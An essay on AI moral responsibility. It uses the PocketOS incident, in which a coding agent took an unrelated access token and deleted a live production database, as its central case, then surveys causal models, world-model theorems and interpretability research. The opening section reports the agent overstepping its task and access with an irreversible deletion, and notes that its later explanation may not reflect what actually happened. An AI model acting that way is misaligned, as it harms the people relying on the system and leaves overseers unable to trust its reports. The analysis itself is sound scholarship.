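# Whether AI systems with internal causal models can be responsible agents

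## The question, the argument and the kinds of responsibility

Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm is a question for both moral philosophy and law. It has become more pressing as companies sell systems that act as well as talk. One firm trains a language model, another builds a tool that lets the model run commands on a computer, and a customer gives the tool a task and leaves it to work out the steps. If those steps do damage, the usual view is that the people and firms involved are responsible and the software is not, because software does not understand what it does. But some AI systems appear to have a causal model inside their networks, a description of which variables affect which others that can be used to compute what would happen if something were changed from outside. That looks like at least a kind of understanding. The dispute is over how much follows from it, and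 in particular whether it makes the system's makers less responsible.

### A deleted database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, Anysphere's coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers test changes away from live data. It ran into a credential mismatch. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how Cursor then looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Railway deleted the storage volume that held the live production database, and the whole sequence took nine seconds.

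Railway agrees on the main points. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that nobody had told the program to delete a database and that the token gave access to everything in the account. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours in case the customer reconsidered, but its programming interface, which Cursor used, carried them out at once. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

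Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories and emails. By Monday, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

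Crane also asked Cursor why it had deleted the database. The reply listed the safety rules it had broken and attributed the deletion to a guess that the command would affect only staging. News reports called this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised caution about details that came from the chatbot itself. That seems right, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action whether or not the explanation matches what happened in the network beforehand. Abdelwahab's post is inconsistent in how it describes the program, saying that it "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" and then, in the next sentence, that it is a next-word predictor behaving as such predictors do.

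### Four premises

Anyone who wants to move some of the responsibility from the companies to the software needs an argument along these lines:

1. The system has an internal causal model.
2. A system that acts on such a model is a reasoning agent.
3. A reasoning agent that causes harm is responsible for it.
4. The system's responsibility reduces that of its developers.

Each premise can be true while the next is false. A system may have a causal model but not use it, in which case premise 2 does not apply to the system. Or it may use the model in a way that few would call reasoning. For example, a route planner on a phone works out how long each road would take and picks the fastest, but most people would hesitate to say that it reasons.

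Part of the hesitation comes from the word "agent". In a thin sense an agent is any system that selects its actions for their expected effects, and the route planner arguably passes. A moral agent is something more, an agent that others can fittingly praise or blame. Premise 2 is easiest to believe in the thin sense and premise 3 needs the moral one, so the argument slides from one meaning to the other unless somebody can show that a causal model is enough for both. ("Coding agent", the trade's name for products like Cursor, settles nothing either way.)

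Young children illustrate the gap between premises 2 and 3. They do things on purpose and cause damage, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* reports the general view that they lack the powers moral responsibility requires. Dogs are another case, since a dog does things and its owner answers for them. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to treat AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated dogs.

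Premise 4 also does not follow from premise 3. If a burglar walks in through a door that the night guard forgot to lock, the burglar's guilt does not make the guard less careless. Premise 4 requires responsibility for a harm to be a fixed amount, so that giving one party a share reduces what is left for the others. That may be true of a bill for damages, but it is much less obvious for blame.

Even if the argument fails, its conclusion could still be true. Someone could reject the first three premises and still think developers are less responsible because no one could have foreseen what the system would do. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame though no person meets the conditions for blame.

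### What "responsible" can mean

Premise 3 is trivially true on one reading of "responsible" and contentious on the others. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain's job made him responsible for the safety of his passengers. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A court held him legally responsible for his negligence, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

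Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought that outcome about, whether or not it deserves blame. This is the only sense in which a storm can be responsible. Few would deny that Cursor was causally responsible for the deletion. But many things can be causally responsible for the same event, and in this case they also included the token stored in a file and the interface that carried out deletions immediately.

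The captain's duty to his passengers is a responsibility of role. It comes with his position, and he had it before anything went wrong. Hart used "role" loosely enough to cover two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. In the PocketOS case, Railway had the job of keeping its customers' data, and PocketOS had duties to the rental firms. Anysphere and Anthropic were the developers, with whatever duties go with building a product that runs commands on other people's machines. PocketOS was also the deployer and user, since it put Cursor into service and gave it the task. It is less clear whether Cursor had a role of its own. It had a task and a set of rules, and if Hart's mountaineers can acquire responsibilities by casual agreement, one might think a program can acquire them by instruction. In *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*,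 Lima and Cha (2020) reject roughly this idea because, on their account, only something capable of acting responsibly can hold such a role, and an AI system does not comprehend the moral consequences of what it does.

Blameworthiness is the degree to which an agent deserves blame for an outcome. A competent adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused the explosion but may deserve no blame for it. Lima and Cha list five conditions that philosophers have thought necessary for blameworthiness: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. They write that an AI system meets only the causal condition, since it is not a moral agent and does not understand its actions. They assert this more than they argue for it, and the four-premise argument challenges the claim about understanding. If a system can work out what its actions will bring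 about, the claim that it understands nothing about them needs a better defence. Even if the system does understand its actions, that would not show that it is a moral agent or that it is free. In the PocketOS case, the open questions about blame are what Cursor had reason to expect when it sent the command, and whether Cursor is the kind of thing that can deserve blame for not checking.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it does not require blame. Under strict liability a firm pays for certain harms even if it took every care, and under vicarious liability an employer pays for harm an employee caused. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) mentions both as cases where a party is "legally responsible" without regard to moral responsibility.

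Blame and the duty to compensate fell on different parties after a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian. Lima and Cha describe the car's safety operator as the main person to blame, while Uber took on the duty to compensate. After the deletion, Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel. Any claim would have to be against companies, since Cursor owns nothing it could pay with.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

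Philosophers also distinguish between kinds of moral responsibility. In a 1996 reply to Susan Wolf, Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to a person when it comes from her values and so shows something about what she stands for. Holding her accountable also involves demanding certain conduct of her and treating her worse when she falls short. This treatment raises a question of fairness that attribution alone does not. Watson thought it might be right to soften this treatment of someone whose circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for the standards, even if the act was fully attributable to her.

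David Shoemaker added answerability in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). On his view, attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability her judgments about what was worth doing, and accountability her regard for other people. Someone can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defended a single unified account. If Shoemaker is right, an AI system might be answerable for a decision without being an appropriate target for resentment, a possibility that a unified account rules out.

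*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adopts Smith's definition, on which an agent is answerable if others can intelligibly ask for her justifying reasons, and distinguishes this from being a fitting target of blame. Cursor appeared answerable in that it gave reasons when Crane asked. But the definition concerns the reasons for which the agent acted, and nobody has established that the guess in the reply had anything to do with the command. As for accountability, Crane directed his fury at Anysphere and Railway, writing that this "isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API".

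### What a causal model is

A small example shows what premise 1 requires. Let H stand for whether a storage volume holds production data, D for whether someone deletes it, and L for whether production data is lost. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Data is lost only if the volume held it and someone deleted the volume, so

L = H × D.

Suppose also that engineers check what a volume holds before they delete it, so H affects D as well. The arrows (H to D, H to L, D to L) and the rule for each variable make up a causal model.

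In an invented example, 30 of 100 volumes hold production data. Engineers delete 35 of the other 70 and, by mistake, one of the 30. The records then contain 36 deletions and one loss, so the probability of a loss given an observed deletion is 1/36, or about 3%. Deletion looks safe in these records because careful people chose what to delete. If a program instead picked one of the 100 volumes at random and deleted it without checking, the chance of a loss would be 30%.

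The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation around this difference. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note of his, sets out three kinds of question. Association is about seeing: what does a symptom tell me about a disease? Intervention is about doing: if I take aspirin, will my headache go? Pearl writes an intervention as do(D = 1), which means setting D to 1 from outside and cutting whatever normally determines it, in this case the engineers' check. With the arrows known and H on record, the records are enough to work out the answer:

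P(L = 1 | do(D = 1)) = P(L = 1 | D = 1, H = 1) × P(H = 1) + P(L = 1 | D = 1, H = 0) × P(H = 0) = 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3.

Counterfactuals, the remaining kind, concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Cursor deleted PocketOS's volume, which held production data, and the data was lost. To work out whether the data would have survived without the command, we keep H at 1, since that is a fact about this volume, set D to 0 and recompute L. L is then 0, meaning the data would have survived. The 30% figure could not have given this answer, because it averages over volumes with H at 1 and volumes with H at 0. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that, in Pearl's framework, a counterfactual also requires a fully specified causal model, including assumptions about the mechanisms.

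The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the line between the last two kinds is blurred, because the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) accepts much of this objection but identifies a practical difference. The simpler counterfactuals that interventions involve can be computed from observed data and the arrows, as in the sum above, while counterfactuals in general require the full rules.

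Both kinds bear on responsibility. Choosing an action requires an answer about interventions. Blame comes afterwards and usually depends on counterfactuals, and there is usually more than one to consider. The data loss depended on Railway's design as well as on Cursor's command. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay in the programming interface would very probably have saved the data too.

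A system can also have a causal model that is wrong. If the reply to Crane was accurate, Cursor in effect assumed that H was 0 without checking, and correctly inferred from that assumption that nothing of value would be lost. That would fit premise 1. But a program with no causal model, which only produced the kind of command that tends to follow a credential error in its training data, could have sent the same command and written the same apology. We can't tell from the PocketOS record which of these happened. To find out, we would need either a proof that capable behaviour requires a model of the world or an examination of the network's internals.

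## What has been proved about capable agents and models of the world

A proof that capable behaviour requires a model of the world would establish premise 1 for every system that meets the proof's conditions, without anyone having to look inside the network. Researchers long disagreed about whether such a model is necessary. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that it is not. Richens, Abel and colleagues, in *General agents contain world models* (2025), summarise his view as the claim that the world is its own best model. On this view, a machine can keep sensing its surroundings as it acts, so it doesn't need to learn an explicit description of them. Richens and colleagues grant that the evidence has mostly supported Brooks, since systems trained without a built-in predictive model now handle a wide range of tasks.

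Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem (1970) shows that, under its assumptions, the best controller of a system responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that any good controller must have a model of the system it controls, although it is often taken to, and people who argue that capable agents need such models used to cite it.

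Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved two stronger theorems, one in 2024 about coping with changes to the environment and one in 2025 about pursuing new goals. In both proofs, a questioner can put an agent in many situations and see what it chooses, but can't look inside it. The proofs show how the questioner could write down a model of the environment from these choices alone, so the information in the model must already be in the agent's policy.

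### Coping with a changed environment

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls below that of the best possible policy. If the best policy averages 0.90 and the agent averages 0.85, its regret is 0.05.

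Suppose someone then intervenes on the environment by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, flipping a yes to a no, or choosing at random among such changes. The agent is told what the intervention was but gets no practice in the altered environment. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret under all such interventions, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its score, including both the arrows and the probabilities. If the regret is small, the decisions determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as those where a variable changes how much the score varies but never its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough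 to find low-regret policies.

The paper's example is a doctor who transfers to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them. To keep judging their risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms are causally related. A medical AI that could do the same job would have to have learned this too.

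An invented case shows how the proof works. A program predicts whether a disk in a server will overheat, scoring 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A questioner tells the program what someone has done to the server and sees only its predictions. When told only that the cooling fan is off, the program predicts overheating. When told that someone is also holding the disk cool, it predicts no overheating. The questioner then announces a lottery. The engineers will switch off the fan, and with probability q they will do nothing else. Otherwise, they will also hold the disk cool.

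Let p be the probability that the disk overheats when someone switches the fan off. Under the lottery it overheats with probability q × p, so predicting overheating is the better bet only while q × p is above one half. As the questioner lowers q from 1, the prediction of a zero-regret program flips at

q = 1/(2p).

If it flips at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8, so the questioner has found the probability of overheating given do(fan off) without looking at the disk.

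Suppose the same method gives an overheating rate of 0.1 with the fan forced on. Since the rate was 0.8 with the fan off, the fan affects the disk. If the questioner then repeats the exercise with nobody touching the fan and gets a rate of 0.17, the fan must be off 10% of the time, because 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The general proof also works backwards, from the variables that directly affect the score to their causes, and then to the causes of those.

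The questioner needs to know the scoring rule and the list of variables in advance. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This is true of most sorting and labelling tasks, and of predictions about a disk, which leave the disk unchanged. It isn't true of coding agents. Cursor's delete command did its damage by changing what was on the storage volume, so the 2024 theorem doesn't cover it. Richens and Everitt expected that later work could drop this simplifying assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version for agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a factory robot that moves about and transforms products.

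The agent must also do well under interventions on every variable in the environment, a harder condition for any real system to meet. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that does well under fewer interventions would still have some of the causal model, but this is a conjecture.

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a blog post that walks through the proof, objects that real agents aren't told about interventions and have to notice them through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied under the post that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder than coping with an announced one, so an agent that manages it must also have the causal model. The reply is sound, since an agent that can cope without an announcement could also cope with one by ignoring it. But fewer agents can meet this harder condition. For example, a program that has no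 temperature reading and isn't told about the fan can't adjust its prediction.

### Pursuing new goals

In their 2025 theorem, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. For each state and action, there is a probability P of moving to each possible next state, and these probabilities never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an approximation of the transition probabilities.

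A goal consists of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot does better to find an engineer.

An agent has failure rate d for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each of those goals is at least (1 − d) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time. This standard is weak in one respect, because it requires the agent only to be competent, not rational or consistent.

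The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose (the example is again invented) that a robot can push a door which opens with some unknown probability P. The questioner gives the robot a choice of two tasks:

- turn left now, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- turn right now, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

After the first turn, the robot keeps going back to the door and pushing it in either case. The better task therefore depends only on P, and the robot's first turn reveals which task it has picked.

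If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings in ten is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent turns right when k is 0, 1 or 2, and left from k = 3 onwards. The questioner sees the switch at 3 and estimates P as 3/10, without the robot having pushed the door. A less competent agent, with d = 0.5 for example, could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes make the estimate more precise again, but they require deeper goals. Each push adds two sub-goals and the first turn adds one, so a goal with ten pushes has a depth of 21.

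Writing P̂ for the questioner's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

If P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the bound at depth n = 2 is about 0.75, which is useless because a guess of 0.5 could never be wrong by more than 0.5. The bound falls to about 0.11 at n = 51 and about 0.03 at n = 501. A much worse agent that reaches only a tenth of the best success rate (d = 0.9) would need to maintain that rate on goals up to depth 4,501 for the same bound of 0.03. So even a high failure rate implies an accurate model if the goals are long enough.

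Rare outcomes are an exception. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, when d = 0.1 and n = 501, the error bound is about 0.002, which is twice the probability itself. An agent could treat the outcome as impossible and still be within the bound. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn such transitions. This gap matters for responsibility because accidents are often rare results of ordinary actions.

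They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With 10,000 steps of training, the average error was 0.066 using goals of depth 10 and 0.034 using goals of depth 50. With 500 steps, it stayed above 0.15 regardless of goal depth, presumably because the agents had learned so little. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still good whenever the average failure rate was low.

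In this experiment, Richens and colleagues built the agents to learn a transition model and use it to choose actions, but hid that model from the estimation procedure. The results therefore show that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices. They aren't evidence that a system built without a model will develop one, and that claim rests on the proof alone.

A further theorem in the same paper shows that agents pursuing only immediate goals need no world model. For example, a robot may know that pushing is its best way to open a door without knowing whether pushing works nine times in ten or once in a hundred. Richens and colleagues prove the theorem with an environment where every action has the same effects. Any policy is then optimal for immediate goals, whatever the probabilities of those effects, so someone observing the policy can't rule out any value for them. This is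 consistent with the 2024 theorem, which also concerns one-off decisions, because there the environment changes and the agent must weigh one probability against another when choosing between lotteries.

### Transition models and causal models

The transition model that the 2025 theorem guarantees is less than a full causal model. In the server example, the state might record each minute whether the fan is off and whether the disk is hot, and one of these might affect the other within the same minute. A transition model gives the probability of each combination in the next minute, given the present combination and the agent's action. It may show that "fan off" and "disk hot" nearly always arrive together, but that would happen whether a dead fan makes the disk hot or a hot disk shuts off the fan.

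An agent could use this table to plan well for any goal, as long as nobody changes how the server works. But if an engineer fits a fan that never cuts out, the agent needs to know whether dead fans cause hot disks or hot disks make fans cut out. The new fan solves the problem in the first case but may do nothing in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge of its environment to handle changes in that environment than to handle new goals.

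They add that a transition model carries some causal information, and leave it to later work to say exactly how much. It covers one kind of intervention, the agent's own actions, because it gives the probability of each next state for each action the agent might take. That may be all the causal knowledge needed to answer a question like "what will happen to this volume if I delete it?" A system with only a transition model could therefore foresee the results of its own actions without knowing what would follow if someone else changed its environment.

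Neither theorem covers counterfactuals. The causal model in the 2024 theorem can be used to predict the effects of interventions, but whether a particular loss would have happened anyway depends on the full rules for each variable. Richens and colleagues say that world models can support counterfactual reasoning and judgments about who caused what, but only with additional assumptions about structure.

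### Randomness, partial sight and uneven ability

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. Coding agents violate both assumptions, because a program like Cursor sees only the files and messages it opens, and language models usually choose their outputs partly by chance.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that act partly at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two either-or tasks would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and nobody could learn anything about P from its choices. Below one half, the proof still holds but gives a looser bound, about 0.05 instead of 0.03 for P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and goals of depth 501. Cifuentes also shows that much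 simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough if the agent doesn't randomise.

The result for partial sight is odd, as Cifuentes says, because it holds even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent. It holds there because the either-or goals refer to the true states and there is no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually get back to the door and push it, whether or not it can tell that it has done so. The agent needs knowledge only for its first move, when it has to pick the likelier task. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if speed counted, and that it does fail in some environments if the goals refer to what the agent can observe. Where everything looks alike, for example, an agent could be perfect at goals of that sort without knowing any of the true probabilities. So the theorem covers partial sight by requiring competence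 at a peculiar kind of task, which the agent may complete without noticing. It is hard to say how much this applies to a coding agent that mistakes production for staging.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take a different approach to agents that observe only part of their environment. They assume that the environment can restart, so a questioner can put the agent through the same history repeatedly. Under this assumption, they show that an agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of what it will observe, rather than of the states behind those observations. This may be a more realistic kind of model to expect.

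A further difficulty is that real systems are good at some things and hopeless at others, while the 2025 theorem, as stated, requires one failure rate across every goal up to depth n. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent that acts only on its current state and goal can't keep any fixed failure rate as goals get deeper without limit. Intuitively, small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 95% as well as possible on each round of a repeated task does only about 8% as well as possible over fifty rounds. This somewhat weakens the idea that long enough goals always imply an accurate model, since few agents could stay competent for long enough.

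Richens and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. Their proof uses only about n goals, all about the transition in question. Lu and colleagues build on this by giving guarantees for one transition at a time. An agent might have an accurate model of logging in to a website and submitting an order, but a very inaccurate one of pages it never needs. Their checking procedure takes the true probability of the transition as an input, however, so it can confirm that an agent has a known probability right but can't discover an unknown one. For a harm like the PocketOS deletion, we would need to know whether Cursor was reliably competent at goals that depended on the results of deleting a volume, and a general finding that it is capable would not be enough.

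### What the authors disclaim

The theorems are about agents that succeed, and the model they recover is of the true environment, not the agent's own picture of it. Richens and colleagues say this explicitly and offer a variant. If the agent performs well according to its own model, correct or not, the same procedure recovers that model instead. The variant is closer to what a judgment of blame requires, because blame depends on what the agent took to be likely. If an agent falsely assumed that a command would touch only staging, that assumption would be part of its own model, not of the true environment. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to prove premise 1.

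Containing a model is also different from using one. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model. Their theorem does not establish whether the agent uses that model for anything, such as planning. Suppose somebody worked out the best first move for every either-or goal and stored the answers in an enormous table. A program that looked up its moves in the table would meet the conditions of the theorem, and a questioner could extract the transition probabilities from it. Yet few people would say that the program plans or works out what its actions will do.

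*An Illustrated Summary* makes the same objection to the 2024 paper and calls the term "world model" in its title misleading. On this view, saying that an agent has a world model means that some part of it represents the world and the rest of it uses that part, but the proof concerns only behaviour. The post compares the proof to a well-known theorem in economics that lets an observer reconstruct a utility function from someone's bets. Such a reconstruction doesn't show that the person has a utility function in mind and calculates with it. The post also notes that the questioner chooses the variables, so asking an agent about diet and life expectancy would yield one model, while asking the same agent about sodium and blood pressure would yield another.

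The objection seems right, so the theorems count less against Brooks's view than they first appear to. Brooks denied that intelligent machines need explicit representations. A policy that encodes the transition probabilities without containing anything that represents them would be consistent with that denial and with both theorems. The conference version of Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain", which replaces "need" in the other version's title, is closer to what the proof shows.

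Richens and colleagues also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows. This matters because Lima and Cha list knowledge as a condition for blame, and a policy can contain information that the agent can't use for any other purpose, such as checking a command before sending it. Richens and colleagues do point out that a network's internal activity determines its policy, so whatever the policy encodes must be somewhere in that activity. To learn where it is and whether the network computes anything with it, researchers have to examine the network directly, for example by probing it.

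## What has been found inside trained AI systems

A neural network processes its input in layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Researchers looking for an implicit world model in these numbers usually start with a probe, a small separate program. They run the network in thousands of situations where they know the state of the world, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game, and train the probe to predict that state from the activity. If the probe also succeeds in new situations, the activity contains information about the state.

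But the network may not use that information, and a complicated probe may be computing it rather than reading it from the network. So researchers also change the network's activity to what it would have been in a different state, then let it continue running. If the output changes to fit the new state, the network was using that part of its activity. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, except that it sets a variable inside the network rather than in the outside world.

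### The Othello network

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. After the network had trained on 20 million computer-generated games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained a probe, a second small model, to work out the state of each square from the network's activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when it was used on an untrained network. When the researchers edited the activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared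 with 2.68 without the edit.

These probes were complicated enough that they might have been computing the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Neel Nanda and colleagues settled this in 2023 by showing that a much simpler probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, can also read the board, as long as it labels the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

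Later tests gave mixed results. Two different openings can lead to the same board, and from then on the same moves are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether Othello networks treat such openings alike. The network trained on computer-generated games did well. The one trained on human championship games treated the two openings differently in most pairs, and failed as soon as the researchers forced it into unusual moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can wrongly indicate a sound world model, and cites a finding that the Othello network's model is fragmented.

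Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, complains that people use the term for everything from video generators to action policies. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, a network has a world model if someone can read the state of the world from its activity. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, the network must use it, and it must carry over to new situations. Premise 1 requires something close to the strong sense, because a system can't reliably use contradictory fragments to compute the results of a change.

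### A street map of Manhattan

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues turned taxi rides between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections into lists of directions ("north, north-west, east") and trained networks to predict the next turn. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random wandering. All of them did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible.

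The researchers tried to draw the map implied by the random-route network's directions. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. When they replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

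That conclusion now looks wrong for the random-route network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activity to move the taxi, in effect, to another intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of test cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection and 0% without an edit.

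Beckmann and colleagues also tested for streets. After they inserted an intersection and gave the network a move, the activity for the correct next intersection rose more than that for any other on 77% of streets. This is closer to a causal model than the Othello board is, because it links a state and an action to the state that follows. The network also had activity that represents the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, the network's moves stayed legal, but it had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

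The impossible streets seem to have come from the network confusing one intersection with another. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the signal for the current position weakens and the pattern for a different intersection can override it. The network then makes a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on a severe detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so their explanation covers most of the illegal turns on ordinary rides but perhaps a quarter of the failures on detours.

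In the shortest-route network, however, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% of the intersections to the same standard. The network also failed every severe detour, so the original verdict on it stands. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that the training data explains the difference. Random rides and random Othello games cover all of their worlds, while sensible routes and expert games cover only a small part. Most of the data language models learn from is closer to the sensible routes, because people write down what they found worth describing.

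The taxi network's errors, like the one in Cursor's reply to Crane, are sound inferences about the wrong situation. Beckmann and colleagues have shown that this can happen inside a network, but nobody has shown that it happened inside Claude.

### Planetary orbits

A network can also predict a system very accurately without representing what drives it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to state the gravitational force on a planet, a new task that should be easy for anything that has learned Newton's laws, but it did badly. They looked for the formula that best described its answers and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas ignored distance. For a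 comparison program given the true masses, positions and velocities, the formula was Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were near each other, and it learned this poorly. With ordinary numbers as input, a network that received the last 100 positions came to represent the shape of the planet's ellipse, which is how Kepler described an orbit, but a probe could still read Newton's forces only roughly. When the network was given only the last two positions, a probe could read the forces almost perfectly (0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.9 before).

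Networks of this type can come to represent forces, but training for accurate prediction doesn't guarantee it. The network that fitted ellipses made the better long-range predictions. The difference would matter if someone pushed the planet, because an ellipse describes only its undisturbed path, whereas a force law can also be used to predict the effect of the push. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't edit the network's activity, so their evidence that it uses the forces it represents is weaker than the evidence that the taxi network uses its map.

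### Planning ahead

A language model produces text one word or word-fragment at a time, but it may plan some words in advance. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of this because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. By the end of the first line, the model's internal activity already represented candidate rhymes for the second. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the model wrote a different second line.

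Work on smaller, openly available models has produced mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma2 9B has an internal feature for words that rhyme with "night", and that this feature is also active at the line break, before the second line begins. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature, but it is not active at the break. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes predicted the rhyme more accurately from the line break than from the start of the next line, and that the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in a Gemma-3 model with one billion parameters to 0.38 in one with 27 billion. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen-3 14B starts the second line "with little planning", and that features for the approaching end of the line become active only about halfway through it. If planning increases with size, the much larger models behind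 today's coding agents probably do more of it, but these studies didn't test them.

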